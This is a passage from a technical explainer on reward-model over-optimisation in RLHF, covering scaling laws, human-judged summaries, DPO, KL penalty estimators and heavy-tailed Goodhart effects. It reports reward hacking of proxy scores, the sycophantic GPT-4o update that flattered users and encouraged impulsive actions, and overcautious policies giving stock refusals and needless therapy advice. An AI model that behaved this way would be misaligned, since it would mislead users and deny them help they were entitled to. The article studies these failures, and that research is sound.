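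With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size and only β changed. Under both methods, β fell as the reward model grew. These trends were regular enough for the researchers to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

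When d is 1, log d is zero, so the fitted gold score at 1 nat is α. Because α is the same for all the reward models, their fitted curves all pass through the same point there. On this fit, the size of the reward model makes no difference at 1 nat and a growing difference beyond it.

For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. In best-of-n, the same change would multiply the KL at the peak by only 1.6. This sensitivity to β helps a developer who can afford a better reward model, but it also means that a small error in estimating β can put the predicted peak far from the true one.

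More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, as measured by log loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the reward model gives to the correct label. Guessing gives log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over the different sizes, 2,000 comparisons brought the loss down only to 0.686, while 8,000 brought it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the reward models needed new comparisons rather than more training.

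Larger reward models generally improved faster above the threshold, but they did not reach it much sooner than small ones. Gao and colleagues suspected that the second finding was an artefact of their set-up, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

They also hypothesised that only the loss on held-out comparisons matters, so that a small reward model trained on plenty of data would withstand optimisation as well as a large one trained on little, provided their losses matched. The gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. But two reward models can have the same loss while making their mistakes on very different outputs. As Gans's three-answer example showed, a rare mistake at the top of the ranking can undo all the gains, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the loss alone.

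The researchers found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one for the peak gain.

### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. Both policies were optimised against a proxy with 12 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the larger policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which is the amount by which the proxy overstated the improvement, was also almost the same for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. After the same number of training steps, it had also moved less far from its starting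 point, as measured by KL. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

Their tentative explanation treats tuning as a form of Bayesian inference. Tilting changes the starting probabilities the way Bayes' rule updates a prior, with the proxy score as the evidence. A larger model would then start with a better prior, in that it imitates the human-written answers better, without optimising any harder against the reward model.

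A result this surprising needs support from more than two policy sizes, and the researchers describe their look at the question as brief. If it holds, a developer who moves to a larger policy can keep roughly the same KL limit but should expect less benefit from optimising up to it.

### Why KL cannot compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also more to do the same damage. The two methods use up KL in very different ways, so this difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler.

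In best-of-n, doubling the number of draws adds at most 0.69 nats of KL. In PPO, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. So d, the square root of the KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose that during training the policy learns to start every answer with "Certainly", which the reference policy did one time in ten, and that the reward model scores answers the same with or without the word. This change alone adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence without affecting the score.

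By the formula, a PPO run that overshoots the peak has lost its whole gain when d reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak, which takes about 2.7 times as many steps. Best-of-n with a peak at 6 nats would have to reach 24 nats to lose its whole gain, which would take about 70 billion draws per prompt. That many draws is impractical, and the formula may well fail long before then. In practice it is therefore much easier to ruin a policy with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, even though reinforcement learning does less damage per nat.

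OpenAI had already warned in its earlier article that "not all nats are equal". So the article's comparison between 10 nats of reinforcement learning and 60,000 draws matches the two methods by KL, and doesn't imply that they produce equally good or equally damaged answers. The paper's lead author, posting online as leogao, said the team had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

The proxy score is a better common scale because both methods directly raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score early on to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score later peaked higher.

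### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues relate their constants to types of Goodhart failure. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. In the noisy-scorer example, the slopes are 2 and 1, so the difference is 1. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. If that is right, β falling as reward models get larger would mean that larger reward models are more robust, and periodically retraining the reward model should reduce the loss from β but not the loss from α.

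This is a useful way to think about the curve, but the constants don't separate the causes cleanly. Under reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at 1 nat, so its value depends on the choice of unit. Measuring KL in bits would shift every log d by a constant, and α would absorb that constant multiplied by β. One reader in the online discussion doubted that Goodhart effects would separate so neatly. leogao replied that some of the regressional effect can be isolated but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

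In the formulas, R also falls towards minus infinity as d grows, and Gao and colleagues describe the loss as unbounded. With best-of-n, however, the loss must have a limit if answers have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many answers and the average gold score can't fall below that of the worst one. The curve must therefore level off somewhere, and the formula can only describe the range in which someone has tested it.

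### What the gold scorer can't reveal

The gold scorer's labels are less noisy than human labels would be. The answer with the higher gold score is always labelled as better, however small the difference, so the same pair always gets the same label. The researchers tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but got noisier results and went back to fixed labels. They also used a single family of models, one set of prompts and mostly default settings for PPO. They saw curves of a similar shape with WebGPT but did not analyse them in as much detail.

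A more serious problem is that the gold scorer and the proxies may make the same mistakes, because they share an architecture and the proxies learned from the gold scorer's labels. If both give too much credit to confident answers, both scores rise as the policy grows more confident, and the experiment records an improvement where a person would see none. In the published 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues therefore say that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold scorer in size. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold scorer. Some of the fall in β for larger reward models could therefore come from shared mistakes rather than better judgement, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

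The experiment also does not measure the gap between what people label and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have given the behaviour a high score too. In the online discussion, leogao listed three gaps: the reward model may not fit its data, it may do worse on unfamiliar outputs, and the data may not reflect what people intend. The experiment covers only the first two. In his summary of the paper, he wrote that the third "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of giving an AI system the right objective.

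Later work with gold scorers has the same weakness. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold scorer on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs held out from training. People wrote all of those stories, and the researchers caution that this figure doesn't show how reliably the scorer judges stories a policy writes after optimisation.

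## Whether the curve holds with people, other training methods and more data

Gao and colleagues measured how a small reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's. Their curve matters to a developer only if people would agree with the larger model and the curve holds under other training methods. The evidence from people is older and more limited than the evidence from gold scorers, but it includes one clear rise and fall in how people judged the output.

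### People judging summaries

Two years before the gold-scorer experiments, Stiennon and colleagues tuned several policies against the same reward model, an early version trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the reference policy and others moved far from it. They then measured how often labellers preferred each policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the summaries the posters had written.

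A little optimisation raised that share. More optimisation lowered it, although the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

The researchers published some summaries from a policy 250 nats away from the reference policy. In one post, someone complained that a landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. The policy's summary included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" followed by a misspelt plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work computer and a flatmate's rent use almost the same wording, including "stubbornly" and the three question marks, but still give the rough gist of each post. By the formula for best-of-n, reaching 250 nats would take about 10¹⁰⁹ draws,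 so only a method that changes the parameters could have produced these summaries. They show the far end of the curve, well past the roughly 10 nats at which OpenAI placed the start of the decline.

The labellers were reliable judges. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The summaries were also short enough to check against the post. So the experiment is good evidence that the decline isn't an artefact of using a model as the judge. It is weaker evidence for the curve's exact shape, because it covers one task and one reward model, and the researchers fitted no formula to the results.

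They also mention, without showing the data, that people judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n to be similar in quality when the average proxy score was the same, although PPO had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues later got a similar result with their gold scorer.

Tuning was still useful. The team trained its next reward model partly on comparisons of outputs from policies tuned against the early one. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy tuned against a later reward model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

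### Conversations with an assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied open-ended conversation instead of summaries. Crowdworkers talked to models built by the AI company Anthropic and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices, then used PPO to tune policies against them.

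Asking people to judge every stage of training is slow and expensive, so the researchers began with a cheaper check. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one as the proxy during tuning and the other only to measure the results. The two models' average scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the proxy's were higher. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

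This gap between two scores is weaker evidence than a fall in quality. It also misses any mistake that both halves of the data share. If crowdworkers favoured long replies, both reward models would learn to score long replies highly, and their scores would still match as the replies grew longer. The researchers say the test is inconclusive for this reason. The split can expose a policy that exploits accidents of one half, which is close to ordinary overfitting. The researchers came nearer to showing a decline in another set of runs, where policies tuned against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter one, though some of those runs became unstable and stopped early.

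The researchers did return to human judges for a later policy. Crowdworkers talked with versions saved at different points in training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A difference in proxy score also predicts log odds, so it can be converted to the same scale at 174 points per unit.

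The crowdworkers' ratings rose substantially during training, but much less than the reward model predicted. Exploitation of the reward model is only one possible reason for the gap. In training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the test the two competing versions also wrote all the earlier replies. When the researchers applied the reward model to the test conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. Adding up score differences may also exaggerate a lead, because if A beats B by 2 units and B beats C by 2, A does not necessarily beat C by 4. The result confirms that proxy scores overstate progress, but it doesn't identify a turning point, and training may have ended before one.

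The KL penalty can hardly explain the lack of a recorded decline. It took 0.001 off the score for each nat, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to about a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison, instead of 50%.

Bai and colleagues noticed one kind of over-optimisation by reading the outputs. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The policies' proxy scores for harmlessness had risen into the upper tail of the comparison data, while their scores for helpfulness were still in the ordinary range.

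The researchers traced this to how they had collected the data. To explore the models' weaknesses, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the *more* harmful of the two. Their choices showed what to avoid but not what a very good answer to a delicate question would look like, so a stock refusal could score near the top. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The case shows that a policy can be past the turning point on one kind of prompt and short of it on another, which an average over all prompts would hide.

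### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

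OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

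OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update.

People supplied both the new training signal and the favourable trial results, but OpenAI still regretted the outcome within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given just after reading an answer is a proxy for what people want, and it may miss how the answer affects someone over the following weeks.

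The OpenAI case is much weaker as evidence for the curve. OpenAI published neither KL divergences nor ratings from successive stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether less of the same training would have improved the model. The company's explanation rests on an early assessment of several changes made at once. Changing the mix of signals also changes the scorer, and a policy trained against a worse scorer can get worse without passing any turning point.

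### Tuning without a separate scorer

Best-of-n and PPO both need a program that scores new outputs. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without one and trains the policy on the preference data itself. The method starts from the formula for the tilted policy, p(y) = q(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z, and solves it for the score:

r(y) = (1/λ) · log( p(y) / q(y) ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the log odds r(A) − r(B) that people prefer answer A to answer B:

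log odds = (1/λ) · [ log( p(A)/q(A) ) − log( p(B)/q(B) ) ]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities under the tuned policy and the reference policy. DPO adjusts the tuned policy until these odds match the recorded preferences as closely as possible. Suppose λ is 10 and tuning has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in brackets is log 4, or 1.39. Dividing by λ gives log odds of 0.14, which implies a 53% chance that a person prefers A. To raise that chance to 90%, tuning would have to multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by more than three billion.

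Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the decline still occurs when training uses no scorer. They used the Reddit summaries again, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same difference of log ratios but penalise errors differently. They ran each combination of method and model size at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's summary beat the human-written one.

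This win rate rose and then fell under all three methods as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was weak, most of the large model's runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and got worse over the rest of it.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted these win rates well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but do not favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

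In DPO, the set of comparisons stays frozen, but it constrains the policy only loosely. The loss depends on how the probabilities of two recorded answers change relative to each other. A policy can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may be ones nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first improved and then declined as the preferred answers lost probability, so some of this loss accompanies real progress, but too much does harm.

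A developer can't find the peak by watching the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of comparisons that the policy's implied scores ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate.

Earlier work had shown that DPO makes answers longer, so length was an obvious possible cause. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. The policy must therefore have been exploiting something besides length.

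They also checked how well length alone predicted an answer's implied score. It was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and a better one under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its starting point, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. If so, a small model is not a reliable guide to *which* flaw a large one will exploit.

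The largest model trained with IPO was the exception to the hump, showing little or no over-optimisation. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so training keeps pushing them further apart. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises overshooting it. This may explain the result, but the runs covered a limited range of KL, and a peak could lie beyond it. GPT-4 also judged all the outputs, so any bias it shares with the preference data would hide some of the decline.

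### Recent runs with other scorers

Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the range of scorers more than the range of judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters tuned against judge models of 4 billion parameters, which served as the scorers. The gold scorer's ratings rose at first, then fell late in training. Each published curve comes from a single training run, so differences between the policy sizes could be due to chance.

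The scorer in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) marks each answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then slipped, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The final gap was 44 points, so the gold score ended near 28%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold scores come from benchmarks not used in training, so some of each fall may have occurred because what the model learned didn't carry over to new questions.

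Even with the same kind of scorer, the damage ranged from slight to severe. Repeating runs helps to tell whether such differences are due to chance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied retraining the scorer between rounds, used eight random seeds for most of its settings. It too used a reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human labellers.

### How much more preference data helps

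In both experiments with human labels, extra data made reward models only slightly more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy each time they doubled the number of comparisons. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data gives about 1.0 point per doubling, if its logarithms are natural. But accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't determine how much a policy can gain.

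Aouad and colleagues approached the question of gain from theory. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p expresses how widely a comparison made for one prompt is useful for others. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

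gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The minimum appears because two separate arguments each set a ceiling, and the lower ceiling applies.

The ceiling from K follows from a standard inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the tuned policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t times an answer's advantage over the average reward, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

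gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Tilting towards the true reward would produce exactly this gain, so by the inequality no scorer can do better than a perfect one.

The ceiling from M depends on how many answers have been compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the developer can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation. Setting N to 1 + 2pM, where the extra 1 allows for falling back on an average answer, gives the second term. The ceiling would hold even if each comparison revealed the exact true rewards of both answers, so training the reward model better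 could not raise it.

A simple scheme achieves at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the maximum gain when K and pM are large. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, the developer then draws about exp(K) of the relevant answers and returns the highest-ranked. The scheme also works with noisy labels if the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins.

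The practical advice is to let K grow like log M. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to log M, and ten times as many draws in best-of-n add 2.3 nats, so a developer with ten times the data can use about ten times as many draws. Aouad and colleagues warn that growing K faster risks over-optimisation, but their theorem shows only that the gain stops rising. The proxy in their proof equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the average true reward, so any decline has to come from the errors of a real reward model.

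Their experiment used such reward models, with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. The researchers then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. They also imitated a tilted policy by reweighting the same answers. To see how the peak gain depends on M, they fitted a straight line against each of four functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation each line explains, for some of the settings.

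| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label at random, with odds that depended on the difference in gold scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, yet the pattern survived with a somewhat looser fit. (The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract holds only for exact labels.)

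The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or to √M. It can barely separate √(log M) from log M, because a graph of one against the other is almost a straight line over this range. The difference was statistically significant in favour of √(log M) with exact labels and the two larger proxies, but not significant with the smallest proxy.

Under the law, more data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6. The theoretical ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so it rises by about 11%. That figure leaves out p, which probably matters. Best-of-8,192 is 8.0 nats from the reference policy, and with p = 1 the ceiling from the data would exceed the ceiling from K at about 1,500 comparisons. Yet the measured gains followed the same trend up to 300,000. If the theory explains this, p must be about 1 in 200 or less,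 and the same tenfold increase in data would then raise the ceiling by 18%. Alternatively, the proxies may fall so far short of the ceiling that extra data helps them for reasons outside the theory.

Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, so the trend may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. Their best-of-n results stop at 8 nats from the starting model, whereas the policy that wrote about the landlord's fridge had moved 250 nats. They also didn't train a policy or have people judge the answers, and they list policy training and human preferences among the next things to test.

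## What the KL penalty and the reference model do, and where they fail

The policy that wrote about the landlord's fridge had moved 250 nats from its reference policy. The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against such drift. The best policy under the penalty has an exact formula, but how well the penalty works depends on how the developer computes it and what kind of errors the scorer makes.

### The objective and its solution

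Let p be the tuned policy, q the reference policy and r(y) the proxy score of output y. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

(average of r(y) under p) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where β is the price of one nat. (It is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) Written out, the whole objective is the average of r(y) − β · log( p(y)/q(y) ) under p.

Now take the tilted policy with λ = 1/β and call it p*. Its formula, solved for the score as in DPO, is r(y) = β · log( p*(y)/q(y) ) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels q and leaves

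β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are the same, so the tilted policy is the only optimum. This calculation doesn't use the true reward. In Gans's three-answer example, the true reward peaked near λ = 29, which corresponds to a β of about 0.034, but a developer who knew only the proxy scores could not have worked out that value.

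*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Gao and colleagues also used this interpretation. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds the output inoffensive, and β is 1. An output with a 90% chance of passing keeps 0.9 of its weight, and one with a 10% chance keeps 0.1. The result is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's outputs, given that the reader found them inoffensive.

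If β is 0.5 instead, the factors become 0.81 and 0.01, as though two independent readers had both approved. But the calculation has counted a single scorer's judgement twice, including its mistakes. On this interpretation, a developer who keeps lowering β is treating the same source as more and more evidence.

The interpretation also explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect scorer, and would still be a problem, because nobody wants a model that gives only its best answer. They concede that their interpretation offers little help in choosing β.

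### Computing the penalty token by token

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log( p(y)/q(y) ) is a sum with one term for each token. Implementations usually apply the score at the end of the output and spread the penalty over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. With β = 0.1, a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.8 and the reference policy 0.2 adds 0.1 · log 4, or 0.14, to the penalty. A token to which the policy gives a lower probability than the reference policy does reduces the penalty.

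Refunds make this estimate noisy, and developers have adopted others. Write ρ for q/p, the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the tuned policy's. Three common estimates are

K1 = −log ρ

K2 = ½ (log ρ)²

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

For a choice between two tokens, they work out as follows:

| | Token A | Token B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
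| Reference policy's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| K1 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.83 |
| K2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| K3 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.83 |

The true divergence is 0.83 nats. K1 and K3 both average to this value, but K3 varies less and is never negative. K2 is too high here. K3 looks like the best choice from this table, and many developers have chosen it.

But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to where the estimate is used. A developer can put it *in the reward*, subtracting it from the score as a plain number before computing the policy gradient, or *in the loss*, where the software differentiates the estimate itself. Changing the parameters alters both the estimate for each token and how often the policy produces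 that token, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to training but no penalty, because the changes in K1 average to zero. Raising token A's probability by a tiny amount ε raises its K1 by ε/0.8 and lowers token B's by ε/0.2. The policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average change is 0.8(ε/0.8) − 0.2(ε/0.2) = ε − ε = 0.

K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but its gradient is that of KL(q ‖ p), with the two policies swapped. The best policy then has the form p(y) = β · q(y) / (c − r(y)), where c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The difference can be large. Take the council's summariser again, with scores of 0 for vague summaries, 1/2 for useful ones and 1 for strings of names, and set β to 0.2:

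| | Vague | Useful | String of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Best policy with KL(p ‖ q) | 8.8% | 69.5% | 21.7% |
| Best policy with KL(q ‖ p) | 12.0% | 15.5% | 72.5% |

The swapped divergence mainly punishes a policy for abandoning what the reference policy often writes. As long as some vague and useful summaries remain, it costs little to put most of the probability on something that was rare. (The example treats a whole summary as one choice. Real implementations work token by token, where the loss also ignores the way an early token can lead to a passage full of unlikely ones.)

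The K2 estimate has the wrong average, but its gradient is correct for a single choice. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* (2025), which studies models that refine a whole text over several passes, is consistent with this. It reports that only K2 trained stably, while the K1 estimate fell sharply below zero as the policy drifted.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used a program to check the final answers.

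| Estimate | Position | Gradient correct on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The gradient can explain the collapse with K3 in the reward. For a single token, it equals the gradient of KL(p ‖ q) minus the gradient of KL(q ‖ p), so the supposed penalty partly pushes the policy away from the reference policy. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, was stable but did worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave Qwen relative improvements of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and gave Llama about 16% and 4%.

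These experiments give little direct evidence about over-optimisation, because the checker had few errors for the policy to exploit. But they make older reports harder to compare, since two developers who used the same β may have trained under quite different penalties.

### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Runs with different penalty strengths followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on it. The researchers therefore likened the penalty's effect on the gold score to early stopping.

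If proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, setting λ = 1/β turns the tilted policy's KL divergence of λ²σ²/2 into σ²/(2β²), which is where training would settle. With σ = 1, that is 12.5 nats for a β of 0.2 and 50 nats for a β of 0.1. If output quality peaked at 20 nats, the first run would stop short of the peak and the second would go far past it. Because halving β quadruples the divergence, a developer who picks β by habit has little idea which side of the peak the policy will end up on.

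The researchers warned that their finding might be especially sensitive to the training settings. They noted that PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they didn't know why.

A later experiment had less discouraging results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference data for the reward models and later judged how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer.

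| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Tuned without a penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Tuned with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The researchers stopped every run early, using win rates measured during training. If the penalty only stopped a policy sooner, it should have made little difference here, but it added 4 to 9 points. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned its strength for each model size. They also didn't plot these win rates against KL, so the result doesn't directly contradict the single curve that Gao and colleagues saw. Still, the gain suggests that the path a policy takes can matter as well as the distance, at least with some training settings.

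### Errors with heavy tails

Penalising a policy's KL divergence from the reference model assumes that the policy must move some way from that model before the scorer's errors can do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption is false for some scorers.

They write the proxy score as the true reward plus an error X. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(ax) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive a. Their theorem says that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any average score and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that score within that limit.

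A calculation shows how. Suppose errors exceed t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1. An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Let the tuned policy produce such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behave like the reference policy. This costs

0.001 · log( 0.001 / 10⁻¹² ) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010

or about 0.02 nats. It adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average score, and in fact about 2,000, because errors above one million average two million in this distribution.

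Larger errors can raise the score with even less KL divergence. Errors above one billion have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Producing them one time in 100,000 adds at least 10,000 to the score and about 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence. For any β, large enough errors, produced rarely enough, raise the score by more than the penalty. The tilted policy doesn't exist here, because the sum Z that should rescale its probabilities is infinite.

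By contrast, if the errors have an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability exp(−t), raising the average error by m requires a KL divergence of at least m − log(1 + m) nats. A gain of 1,000 requires at least about 993 nats, and 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.21.

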